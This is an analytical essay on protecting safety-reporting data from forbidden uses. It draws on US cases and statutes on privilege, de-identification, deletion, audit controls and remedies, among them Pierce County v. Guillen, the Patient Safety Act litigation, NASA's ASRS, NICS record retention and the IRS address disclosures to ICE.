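Congress needed three attempts to protect highway safety data. It pays state and local governments to fix dangerous roads if they first survey all their public roads for hazards. States feared that the surveys would give accident victims' lawyers a list of hazards that officials knew about and had not yet fixed. The opinion in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), available on FindLaw, recounts what happened next:

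- In 1987 Congress barred courts from admitting data "compiled" for the programme as evidence. Some state courts held that lawyers could still demand the data before trial.
- In 1991 Congress added immunity from discovery. Some courts had also held that the clause covered only what an agency generated itself, leaving out records it gathered from others.
- In 1995 Congress changed "compiled" to "compiled or collected".

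The word "collected" raised the new question of whether a sheriff's original accident report also becomes secret when a public works department collects a copy to apply for federal money. Police write these reports whether or not a road safety programme exists.

Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington, in July 1996. The county had already applied twice for money to improve the intersection, and approval came three weeks after her death. When her family's lawyer asked for the intersection's accident records, the county refused. It argued that once the public works department had collected a report for its funding application, nobody could get that report from the sheriff either.

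The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The public works department could withhold records it had collected for the programme, but the sheriff could not withhold reports his office had written and kept for law enforcement. The Court saw no sign that Congress wanted to leave accident victims worse off than if the programme had never existed.

Protecting reports made to an agency, but not records the firm would have kept anyway, is a sensible principle for any reporting regime. Under it, the worker's lawyer could not demand the hoist report from the safety agency but could demand the firm's maintenance log. However, the lawyer has to know where the unprotected copy is, and the principle doesn't help if the protected copy is the only one.

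### The Patient Safety Act

American hospitals have kept records this way, with the only copy in a protected system. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 followed the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and attributed most errors to faulty systems. Hospitals had little reason to share accounts of their errors if patients' lawyers could demand them.

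Under the Act, a hospital can collect information about errors in an internal "patient safety evaluation system" and send it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies errors from many hospitals. Taking part is voluntary, and the organisation does not have to be part of the government. The Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) describes one that served an alliance of 116 academic medical centres and their affiliated hospitals.

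Material that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation becomes "patient safety work product". With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it by civil, criminal or administrative subpoena, and this rule overrides other federal, state, local and tribal law. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product faces a civil penalty.

The privilege can block regulators as well as patients. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let the state's licensing department see Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. Walgreens kept no other reports of those errors, and the court mentioned no state law in its opinion that required it to.

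The Act does not cover medical records, billing information, other original records, or information that a hospital collects separately from the system. Sending a copy of a record to the patient safety organisation does not make it privileged. But these exceptions do not clearly settle whether a report is privileged when a hospital writes it to satisfy both the patient safety organisation and a state regulation.

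### Kentucky's answer

Luvetta Goff died during back surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital in January 2011. That day, a nurse filed a report in the hospital's patient safety system, which staff used for all incidents. When Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report, the surgeons claimed the privilege.

Patients and their families have a strong argument for access to incident reports, because someone who was under anaesthetic cannot describe what went wrong and the only witnesses may work for the hospital. Kentucky already required hospitals to keep these reports before the Act, and families could obtain them in malpractice cases. If a hospital could make the reports secret by entering them in a different database, families would lose access to records they could previously obtain, under a law meant to encourage additional reporting.

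Supporters of the privilege argue that it affects what staff will write. Justice Abramson, dissenting in *Tibbs*, warned that hospitals would be reluctant to join if judges could search the protected system for facts. She agreed that families were entitled to the information in state-required reports, but thought the hospital should supply it from its ordinary records. When the surgeons asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, a patient safety organisation and the American Medical Association supported them, arguing that the ruling undermined efforts to reduce costs and deaths (Univ. HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and AMA, 2015).

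The lead opinion in *Tibbs* held that information normally found in a state-required incident report could not be privileged. The trial judge was to read the report in private and separate that information from anything the Act protected. But only three justices supported this reasoning, so it did not bind later courts.

In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services warned that some hospitals were misusing the Act. Some kept required records only in the protected system. Others made a required record outside the system, put a copy inside it, destroyed the original and refused to disclose the copy. In its guidance, the department treated such records as unprotected wherever the hospital kept them.

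Later that year, the Supreme Court of Kentucky adopted a compromise in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016). If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting and record-keeping duties, a judge has no reason to look inside its protected system. Otherwise, the judge can search the system and release whatever the state-required reports would usually contain. This rewards hospitals for keeping proper records outside the protected system. The majority accepted that routine searches would discourage hospitals from taking part, but cited no figures on whether *Tibbs* had discouraged them.

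The trial judge in *Clouse* protected only documents created for the "sole purpose" of reporting to the patient safety organisation. The Supreme Court of Kentucky replaced this test, so a document with two purposes can lose protection only for the information in it that the state requires. CIRCIA's clause on working papers uses the stricter "sole purpose" test.

### The fall at Baptist Health Paducah

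The Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025) shows how the compromise works for two documents about one event. Marietta Jones, a patient, fell on her way to the bathroom in May 2022 and broke her hip. Liver disease had affected her mental state, so she could not remember the fall, and her medical record did not explain where or how it happened. The hospital had an 8-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of why she fell and how to prevent another fall.

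The trial judge ordered the hospital to hand over the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis. The Supreme Court of Kentucky upheld the order for the report but not for the analysis. The report was not privileged because state regulations required hospitals to track incidents and this hospital's policy required a report by the end of the shift. The analysis was privileged in full because the Act has no exception for facts or for a patient's need. The Court pointed out that Jones could still question the staff and request other documents.

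This is close to the division suggested earlier between an open record of what happened and a protected account of the causes. Its weakness is that the hospital decides how much to put in each. If the hospital writes in the incident report only that a patient fell near the bathroom, Jones depends on what the staff remember years later.

The state regulation was also vague. It required "effective procedures for tracking incidents" and gave transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors as examples. The hospital argued that the regulation did not cover falls, and the Court had to decide. A regulation could avoid this dispute by listing which events must be reported and which facts each report must contain, such as the time, the place, who was present and the known injuries.

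### Florida's constitutional right

Florida's patients have a stronger claim than Kentucky's. In 2004 voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients access to records of any "adverse medical incident". The definition includes mistakes that could have caused injury but did not.

Marie Charles's family sued Southern Baptist Hospital, alleging that it had injured her and left her needing constant care. The hospital withheld some occurrence reports because, it said, it had sent them to its patient safety organisation (Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*). The trial court ordered the hospital to release its incident records, but an appeals court overturned that order, according to WFSU's *Jean Charles Jr., etc., et al., v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2016).

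In January 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family and held that the federal Act did not override Amendment 7. Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017) summarises the court's reasoning that a hospital cannot shield a document that state law leaves open just by choosing to put it in the federal system. WUSF (2017) reported that two justices dissented, arguing that the court should not have ruled because the parties had already settled. The U.S. Supreme Court later declined to hear the hospital's appeal, according to Certpool's *Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc. v. Jean Charles, Jr*.

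Florida's First District Court of Appeal has since read *Charles* narrowly. It protected a report that a hospital had sent to its patient safety organisation, holding that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. The event in the report was not an "adverse incident" under Florida's reporting statute, so the hospital had not written the report to comply with state law. If other courts follow this ruling, patients will be able to see the reports that Florida requires but not those that hospitals make voluntarily.

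### A state promise against a federal subpoena

The Patient Safety Act can override state discovery rules because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. For the same reason, a state's promise of confidentiality may not bind a federal investigator.

Oregon requires pharmacies to report prescriptions for many controlled drugs, including the patient's name and address, to a state database that receives about 700,000 records a year. State law allowed disclosure to law enforcement only under a court order based on probable cause, meaning good reason to suspect a crime. Under federal law, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can subpoena records relevant to a drug investigation without going to a judge first. In September 2012 it used this power to demand the records of one patient and two doctors.

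Oregon asked a federal court to declare that the DEA needed a court order. The state conceded that federal law overrode the probable cause requirement, but argued that a judge should still approve each subpoena first. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), four patients and a doctor joined the case and argued that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, required a warrant. In 2014 the trial judge agreed with them, according to the ACLU's *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. Drug Enforcement Administration*.

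The Ninth Circuit's *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) reversed that decision. Congress had let the DEA issue subpoenas first and go to court only if someone refused to comply. Oregon's law was invalid because it obstructed this scheme by requiring a court order every time. The court did not decide whether the Fourth Amendment required a warrant, because the patients and the doctor had no evidence that the DEA was seeking their records and so could not bring the claim.

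Oregon can still refuse a subpoena and make the DEA ask a judge to enforce it. The Ninth Circuit called this a "critical safeguard", but it works only if state officials are willing to refuse. If they comply, the patient may never learn of the subpoena. A state could require its agency to review every subpoena and contest any that seems too broad. That would probably be safer than ordering the agency to refuse them all, which would recreate the obstacle the court removed.

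### Testing the clause

A drafter can test a clause by listing who could compel production of the data, under which law, and whether the clause binds them. For example, a state safety agency might collect near-miss reports under a state statute that forbids it to release them without a court order.

| Who can compel production? | Under which law? | Does the clause bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist | State public records law | Probably, but the statute should name that law |
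| An injured worker suing in state court | State discovery rules | Only until a judge orders production, so the statute needs an immunity from discovery |
| Someone suing under federal law in federal court | Federal discovery rules | Perhaps not, since federal courts generally apply federal privilege law to federal claims |
| A federal investigator | A federal subpoena statute | Probably not, if the statute lets the investigator demand records without a judge |
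| Anyone suing the firm | Discovery rules, applied to the firm's own copy | No, because the clause restricts only the agency |

The state can amend the statute to close the gaps for journalists and for lawsuits in its own courts, and to extend the immunity in those courts to the firm's copy. It cannot close the federal gaps alone, but it could ask Congress for a federal privilege. Until it gets one, it should tell firms that federal investigators may see their reports. It can also hold less information, because an agency under subpoena cannot hand over a name it has already deleted.

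## Separating, de-identifying and deleting the data

A legal limit protects people only if officials obey it or a court enforces it in time. An agency can add protection by making a forbidden use difficult as well as unlawful. It can store the reports with another body, remove the names, or delete records that have served their purpose. Each of these measures also makes some legitimate work harder.

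### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport crashed into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after an identical misunderstanding. The crew told United, which had no system for warning other airlines.

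The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following year. It asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its power to punish people would make them less likely to trust the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA does aviation research but cannot suspend a pilot's licence. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

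FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how a report moves through it:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else files a report online or by post. The top of the form, called the identification strip, carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it concerns a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still on it. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the accident investigators in the same way.
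3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. Reports chosen for full analysis enter a public database without names, and NASA destroys the originals.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing, which matters if the FAA learns of a violation from someone else. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she has had no other violation in the past five years, and she can prove that she reported it to NASA within 10 days. This waiver of penalties excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a pilot is unqualified or incompetent.

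A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using ASRS reports "or information derived therefrom" in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The ban therefore covers leads drawn from the reports, which CIRCIA does not clearly cover.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received nearly 2.07 million in total. As with the Danish figures, the rise in reports does not mean that flying became more dangerous.

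The FAA's 2021 guidance states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. The FAA is not a neutral judge of its own programme, but the claim is plausible because NASA has little left to leak once it has returned the strip and destroyed the original.

The main drawback of de-identification is that NASA can no longer phone the first pilot if a second report arrives months later and suggests a common fault. NASA also can't fix hazards itself. It had sent 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, and it relies on the recipients to act. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather, a change that didn't require knowing any pilot's name.

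The system also depends on the two agencies continuing to cooperate. The FAA pays for it under an agreement with NASA, although NASA (2016) says it funds the director itself to protect the system's independence. That agreement is easier to change than the regulation that bans enforcement use.

### A bill on unidentified objects

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe Airspace for Americans Act* (H.R. 5231) would extend this model to sightings of "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the official term for UFOs. As introduced in September 2025, the bill would require the FAA either to receive the reports through the existing programme or to create a similar system just for them. The FAA would then have to share the reports, and all the data it archived about each incident, with the Defense Department's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office.

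The bill copies the ban on using reports for enforcement, but that ban binds only the head of the FAA. The bill does not limit what the Defense Department may do with the reports or require anyone to remove the names first. NASA would remove the names if it followed its usual process. But the archived data could include radar records and conversations between pilots and controllers, which would often identify the flight anyway.

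The bill would stop the FAA from counting a sighting against a pilot's medical certificate and stop airlines from punishing staff for reporting one. A better version would also require de-identification and apply the use limit to every recipient.

### Keeping statistics away from enforcement

An agency can also separate data by purpose. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted with changes in 2018, covers information that a federal agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. Officials may use the information only for those purposes. They need the respondent's informed consent to disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose. Wilful disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison.

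The Act defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. Any use that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits, such as an inspection or a prosecution, falls outside the definition. The Act protects companies as well as people, unlike the Privacy Act.

In practice, this means a statistical agency can take in records that inspectors have collected, but it cannot give them its own identifiable data to help them choose whom to inspect.

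This separation has drawbacks. A statistician who learns from confidential survey answers that a factory's hoist is likely to fail cannot send an inspector there unless the factory agrees. CIPSEA also does not cover reports that an agency collects for both statistics and inspections, so a safety agency that wanted the law's protection would have to run a separate survey, and firms would have to answer twice.

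### Deleting records of gun buyers

American gun law relies on deletion to limit how background-check data is used. Before selling a gun, a licensed dealer normally contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which searches for anything that bars the buyer, such as a felony conviction. The Brady Act of 1993 prohibits the government from using the system to build a register of lawful gun owners. It also requires the system to destroy its records of approved purchases, apart from a transaction number and the date it was assigned.

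But the Act set no deadline for deleting approved buyers' details. The FBI kept them in an "audit log" to check whether staff and dealers were using the system properly, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a temporary log in *NRA v. Reno* (2000). By July 2001 the FBI could keep the details for up to 90 days.

Congress later set a limit of 24 hours, which took effect in July 2004. Krouse's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2022) explains that Congress included the limit in annual spending laws until the 2012 law made it permanent. Federal money may pay only for a system that "require[s] and result[s] in" deletion within that time, so a rule that staff ignored would not be enough.

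The table gives the retention periods described in the Federal Register (2004) and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

| Record | How long the FBI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Approved buyer's identity | Up to 24 hours after telling the dealer to proceed |
| Dealer's number for an approved sale | Up to 90 days |
| Unresolved check | Up to 90 days |
| Refused purchase | 10 years, then transfer to a federal records centre |
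| Transaction number and date | Indefinitely |

Dealers still keep their own forms, which name the buyer, so investigators can trace a particular gun through the shop that sold it. But they have no central list of approved buyers to search.

### The dispute over the September 11 detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained about 1,200 people, and investigators wanted to know whether any had bought guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) gave the FBI 186 names to check against the audit log, according to CBS News' *Justice Nixes Terror Gun Checks*. Two had received approval to buy guns.

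The regulations allowed the FBI to use the log for audits but not for general criminal investigations. In *Checking Names of Prohibited Persons Against Records in the NICS Audit Log* (1 October 2001), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved a limited kind of search. It reasoned that if the FBI looks up someone the law bars from buying a gun and finds an approved purchase, the FBI has found an error in the system. The search is therefore an audit, and the FBI may pass the result to ATF.

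The opinion acknowledged that the "more immediate purpose" was to help the terrorism investigation, but considered this acceptable as long as auditing was also a genuine purpose. The FBI could search only for people it knew the law barred from buying guns, such as immigrants in the country illegally. Suspicion was not enough, nor was a crime that did not affect the right to buy a gun.

On 17 October the department's policy office told the FBI to stop searching the log for investigations while the office reviewed the opinion, according to GAO's *Gun Control* (2002). When the refusal became public in December, a spokeswoman said the searches would have been an improper use of the records. But late that month, the policy office told the FBI that it could, for auditing purposes, search for known prohibited people.

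Attorney General John Ashcroft still said in February 2002 that the Brady Act forbade any use of gun-check data except auditing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ashcroft Tightens Gun Checks but Limits Use of Data*. Democrats in Congress accused him of letting his support for gun rights obstruct the investigation, and a Senate bill would have expressly allowed the FBI to check whether criminal suspects had bought guns.

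Ashcroft's position was closer to the legal opinion than this argument implies, because the opinion never allowed the FBI to search for all 1,200 detainees. But the October order also stopped searches that the opinion did allow.

The opinion's test is a weak model for other use limits because officials can nearly always find a genuine permitted purpose to accompany a forbidden one. A stricter clause would allow only audits that the agency would have run without the forbidden purpose.

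### What the deleted records could have caught

The 24-hour rule would have prevented most of this dispute, since the FBI would have had almost nothing to search. But it also keeps the FBI from correcting many of its own mistakes. In the first six months of the 90-day rule, the FBI tried 235 times to retrieve guns from buyers it had approved and later found ineligible. GAO calculated that next-day deletion would have prevented 228 of those attempts. On average, the FBI took 34 days to discover the error.

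One man passed a background check in September 2001 because the database was missing a court order that barred him from buying a gun. When he tried to buy another gun in October, an examiner found the order, and the FBI used its record of the first check to start retrieving the first gun.

The Justice Department responded by keeping the dealer's number for 90 days. If a court sends late information that includes the transaction number, the FBI can find the dealer, whose form names the buyer. But about half of the 228 cases depended on matching personal details to an earlier purchase, as in this example, and the FBI cannot do that with only a dealer's number.

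The FBI could instead replace each name with a code that it could match if the same person applied again. But anyone who could generate the codes could also test the names of 1,200 detainees and learn which of them had already made a purchase.

The 97% figure overstates the harm done by deletion. Most retrievals concerned sales that went ahead because the FBI had not finished its check within three business days, and the FBI can still keep records of those sales for up to 90 days.

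Deletion also cannot prevent officials from using data as soon as it arrives. In a letter to ATF based on limited public information, Senator Rand Paul (2025) described a system that appears to let the agency's agents request alerts about a named person's background checks for 30 to 180 days. Such a system would not need old records. Drafters therefore have to restrict what officials may do with the data while they hold it.

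### Controls on searching

An agency that must keep identifiable data can still control how people search it. The software can block access to a report until an official enters a case number and a purpose from the permitted-use list. This helps only if someone checks the entries. ICE, for example, obtained taxpayers' addresses after typing "Unknown Address" into a required field.

The agency can also limit which fields people can search by. In November 2021, ATF held nearly 921 million sales records from closed gun dealers, according to Krouse. When GAO audited the system in 2016, staff could search it electronically by a gun's serial number but not by a person's name. They could trace a gun found at a crime scene, but could not easily list every gun a particular person had bought. The limit also blocks investigators who have a good reason to search by name.

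A query log records who searched, when and why. It deters misuse only if people expect someone to read it. ATF inspectors used to compare dealers' records with the FBI's audit log, partly to catch dealers who ran checks on people who were not buying guns. GAO asked five field offices about these comparisons, and none had found misuse. Officials at two of them thought the comparisons did little to deter misuse because dealers did not know about them.

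Deleting the buyers' details also made these detailed comparisons impossible. An agency can reduce this conflict by keeping the log of searches longer than the data, if the log doesn't reveal what the agency deleted.

Another option is to send an answer instead of a file. NICS normally tells a gun dealer whether a sale can proceed, but does not send the buyer's criminal record. A safety agency could tell a licensing body whether a factory had repaired its hoist and keep the near-miss report to itself. The recipient then has to trust the answer, since it cannot see the evidence. The agency should also limit the number of questions, because someone who asks enough of them can reconstruct the file.

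Finally, an agency can keep totals and delete the reports behind them. Before the 24-hour rule began, the FBI planned to run its statistics every day instead of weekly or monthly, which would give it less flexibility, according to the Federal Register notice. Deletion also limits trend analysis because the agency has to choose its questions before the reports are gone. If it counts hoist failures by region and later suspects a particular brake, it can't recount them by brake.

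### When few firms report

Removing names protects firms much less when there are only a few of them. Suppose 400 factories report near misses, and the agency publishes one report without the firm's name. It describes a ten-tonne hoist that failed on the night shift at a factory in the north. Of the 400, 40 have a hoist that large, 5 of those are in the north, and only 1 of those runs a night shift, so anyone who knows the industry can identify the firm.

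Totals can also reveal an individual firm's data. Suppose the north has three cement plants, which filed 2, 4 and 15 reports, and the agency publishes only the total of 21. The manager of the plant that filed 4 can work out that the other two filed 17 between them. If she hears that the smallest plant filed 2, she knows that the third filed 15. If the region had only two plants, she could work out the other plant's count by subtracting her own from the total.

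Leaving out the northern total may not help. If the agency publishes a national total of 140 and the other regions add up to 119, readers can calculate the missing 21. The agency would also have to hide a second region's figure, or combine the north with a neighbouring region.

As a precaution, agencies often publish a figure only if it covers a minimum number of firms and no single firm dominates it. If the agency here required at least five firms, with none responsible for more than half the reports, the northern cement plants would fail both tests. It would have to leave their figures out of the regional tables, even though 15 reports from one plant might be the most useful warning in the data.

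NASA can publish a lot because it receives more than 100,000 reports a year from people across American aviation. An agency that gets reports from only a few companies, as an AI regulator might, would have to publish much less detail or accept that readers will often guess who reported.

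## Detecting and remedying forbidden use

People rarely find out that an agency has misused their data. If an immigration officer knocks on a worker's door, the worker doesn't know whether the officer got the address from an injury report, a tax return or a neighbour.

Daniel Richman, a law professor, learned through someone else's prosecution that the government had searched his old files again. In 2017 he had let the FBI copy his computer for a limited purpose. Investigators later obtained four warrants to search the copy and his online accounts for evidence about leaked government information. They closed that inquiry in 2021 without charging anyone, but kept the files. In September 2025, 18 days before the deadline for charging the former FBI director James Comey, an agent searched the files for Richman's messages with Comey without a new warrant. A judge in Comey's case described the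 search in a ruling that November, and nine days later Richman asked another court for his files back. The court's opinion in *Richman v. United States* (2025) describes these events. If Comey's lawyers had not challenged the evidence, Richman might never have learned of the search.

### Who can see a breach

The US Privacy Act lets people ask an agency for a list of its outside disclosures of their records, but the agency can leave out disclosures that law enforcement requested. The people affected therefore depend on others to notice a breach.

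| Method | What it can show | Who controls it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access audit | Who opened which record, and when | The agency that keeps the log | What happens after a file leaves the agency |
| Inspector general | Logs, emails, contracts and interviews with staff | An official inside the agency, whom the president can usually remove | Anything the office has no time or wish to investigate |
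| Report to the legislature | Totals for each recipient and purpose | The agency, which compiles the figures | Whether any particular disclosure was lawful |
| Whistleblower | What staff know, including things nobody wrote down | The whistleblower | Breaches that no one inside recognises or dares to report |
| Advance notice to a court | A planned disclosure, before any harm | A judge, once the agency files the notice | Data the agency has already sent |

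The IRS has to give Congress yearly figures on its disclosures. A total of 47,289 addresses disclosed for immigration enforcement would have stood out, but Congress could not have told from it whether ICE's requests were valid.

Whistleblowers and a lawsuit revealed much more. The Washington Post reported the faulty disclosures in February 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter, and an IRS official then confirmed them in a sworn declaration, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*. The IRS had sent the addresses six months earlier. The judge had already found violations in November, but the declaration gave her a much better idea of their scale. Even then, the plaintiffs were asking for faster access to the government's documents, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules IRS violated federal law* (2026).

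Whistleblowers take a legal risk. Tax law lets someone with access to returns show them to Congress's tax committees if she suspects misconduct, but showing the same returns to a reporter could be a crime. A drafter should name at least one outside body to which staff can safely show the actual records.

An agency could also notify the people affected. In 1997, Congress required this for some breaches, in a law that also made it a crime for tax officials to look at returns without authority (U.S. Code). But the IRS has to notify a taxpayer only when someone faces criminal charges or, under a later amendment, proposed discipline. If the agency regards a disclosure as official policy, it probably won't discipline anyone, so the people affected won't be notified. A better trigger would be a finding by a court or an inspector general that the disclosure was unlawful.

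### Injunctions and deletion orders

An injunction can stop a forbidden use quickly once someone knows about it. Richman applied for a temporary order on 5 December 2025, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly granted part of it the next day, more than two months after the search. According to the ABA Journal, prosecutors told the court that without the messages they were "effectively enjoined" from investigating or prosecuting Comey.

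An order against the sender alone can leave copies in use, which is why the tax litigation needed a separate order against ICE.

Richman's case was simpler because he sued the United States as a whole. The final order in *Richman v. United States* required the government to return his files and every copy, and to certify that it had not kept or shared any. The order let the government first deposit one sealed copy with another federal court, where investigators could get it only with a warrant and a judge's order. This arrangement is a good model for data that might be needed as evidence, because it blocks casual reuse without destroying the data.

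The temporary order had also covered material "derived" from the files, but the final order described only material "directly obtained or extracted" from them, so it might not cover an agent's notes about what he had read. A statute should let a court issue an order against any agency or contractor that holds the data, and should expressly cover notes, scores and models as well as copies.

It is also difficult to prove that no copies remain. In *Richman v. United States*, the government's certificate was due on 15 December 2025, but compliance was still in dispute the following month, according to a case summary by Vandergriff (2026).

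Courts sometimes order the government to destroy its records of property it has already returned. In *Snitko v. USA*, people who rented safe deposit boxes got their belongings back after an FBI search but kept suing over the FBI's records of the contents. Those records were the main remaining harm to anyone who wanted the contents kept private. The trial judge ruled against the renters, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2024.

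### Keeping the data out of court

A court can also exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, which removes much of the reason to break the rule. But exclusion mainly helps a defendant on trial. Richman faced no charges, and Comey generally could not have had evidence excluded on the ground that the search violated Richman's rights.

Exclusion also has little effect outside criminal trials. *The Supreme Court's Contemporary Silver Platter Doctrine* (2012) describes a line of cases in which the Court allowed illegally seized evidence in other proceedings, which lets the government benefit from the illegal search. Such evidence is generally allowed in deportation hearings. If ICE misused a taxpayer's address, a rule that applied only at criminal trials would not protect him in a deportation hearing, the proceeding he would most likely face. A use limit therefore has to list the proceedings it covers.

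### What 42,695 disclosures might cost

Section 7431 of the tax code lets taxpayers sue the United States when an official knowingly or negligently discloses their information in violation of section 6103. A successful plaintiff receives $1,000 for each unlawful act or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the costs of the case (U.S. Code).

In February 2026 Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken section 6103 about 42,695 times, as Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reported. At $1,000 each, that would come to:

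42,695 × $1,000 = $42,695,000, or about $42.7 million.

The government could owe far less. Her finding didn't award anyone money, and each taxpayer would have to sue or join a class action within two years of discovering the disclosure. Many may not know about it, and people with deportation orders have good reason to avoid federal court. If 1 in 100 sued and each won $1,000, the government would owe about $427,000.

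The government would also rely on an exception for disclosures resulting from "a good faith, but erroneous, interpretation of section 6103". It could point out that the D.C. Circuit had upheld its view that the IRS may disclose an address alone. This argument is weaker for entries such as "Unknown Address", because a requirement to supply an address is hard to read as allowing them.

The bill could also be higher:

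- The figure of 42,695 counts only disclosures where the IRS did not check the address. If the whole transfer was unlawful because it went to the wrong recipient, the number rises to 47,289 and the total to about $47.3 million.
- If ICE staff unlawfully inspected the information or passed it on, each of those acts could count separately.
- A man who lost $60,000 in wages because of an unlawful disclosure could claim the $60,000 instead of $1,000. He could add punitive damages if the disclosure was wilful or grossly negligent.

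If only 427 people sued, they would need to win an average of $100,000 each to reach $42.7 million. That seems unlikely, because each would have to show that the disclosure, and not some other source, caused the loss.

### The Privacy Act pays much less

The Privacy Act also provides for minimum damages of $1,000, but the U.S. Supreme Court has made them hard to collect. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had put the Social Security numbers of people claiming black lung benefits on hearing notices that it sent to other claimants, employers and lawyers. One claimant, Buck Doe, said the disclosure had distressed him greatly. The Court held that he could not receive the $1,000 unless he proved some actual damages.

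In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act cover only proven financial loss. The case concerned a clear change of purpose. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV diagnosis from the FAA but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration to claim disability benefits. In a joint investigation, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, compared their records on tens of thousands of pilots and found him. He lost his pilot's certificate and pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The trial judge held that the exchange of records had violated the Privacy Act, but Cooper could not recover damages because he had claimed only for humiliation and emotional distress.

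Many people will have little sympathy for Cooper, since pilots' medical checks exist to protect others. But the same rule applies to people who have lied to nobody. If an agency unlawfully gives a woman's medical file to her employer and she suffers only months of fear and embarrassment, she recovers nothing. If she loses her job, she may recover her wages, but only if she also shows that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

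A fixed sum like the one in section 7431 suits use limits better, because the usual harm, a loss of privacy, is hard to price. It also gives a lawyer some reason to take a small case. But the sum has to be large enough to matter to the agency, and awards against the United States often come from a general government fund instead of the agency's own budget.

### Standing

A fixed sum doesn't guarantee that a federal court will hear the case. A plaintiff also needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages because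 the false label had stayed in the bureau's own files.

This suggests that people will find it easier to sue over a transfer than over misuse inside one agency. Richman met the test because investigators had searched his files. The court compared the search to intrusion on private affairs, a traditional ground for suing, and found that the harm would continue as long as the government kept the files.

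Someone who only suspects misuse may be unable to challenge it in court. When patients tried to keep the DEA out of Oregon's prescription database, the Ninth Circuit would not hear their claim because they had no evidence that the DEA was seeking their records. They might have needed a lawsuit to get that evidence. A statute can reduce this problem by requiring the agency to tell people that it has disclosed their records, after a delay if needed to protect an investigation.

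### Criminal penalties

Tax officials who wilfully disclose a return without authority face up to five years in prison. Those who only look at one without authority face up to a year, and a federal employee convicted of doing so must also lose their job, according to the text reproduced by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS).

These penalties work best against someone acting alone. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to five years for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. The penalties are much less useful against a transfer that senior officials have approved, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and may already be defending the transfer in court. An employee who followed written legal advice could also argue that she did not act wilfully.

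### Can a use limit be enforced at all?

The main scholarly argument over this is about police searches. In *Of Diaries and Data Banks*, Krent (1995) proposed that the Fourth Amendment should restrict what the government does with material it has lawfully seized.

*Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (Kerr, 2015) applied a similar idea to computers. Kerr accepts that investigators have to take a whole computer, because they can't sort its files on the spot, and that they may have to look through all of them to find what the warrant describes. But he argues that if they then use a file the warrant doesn't cover, the warrant no longer justifies having seized that file. He makes an exception for emergencies, so an officer who finds plans for a bombing while looking for evidence of fraud could act on them.

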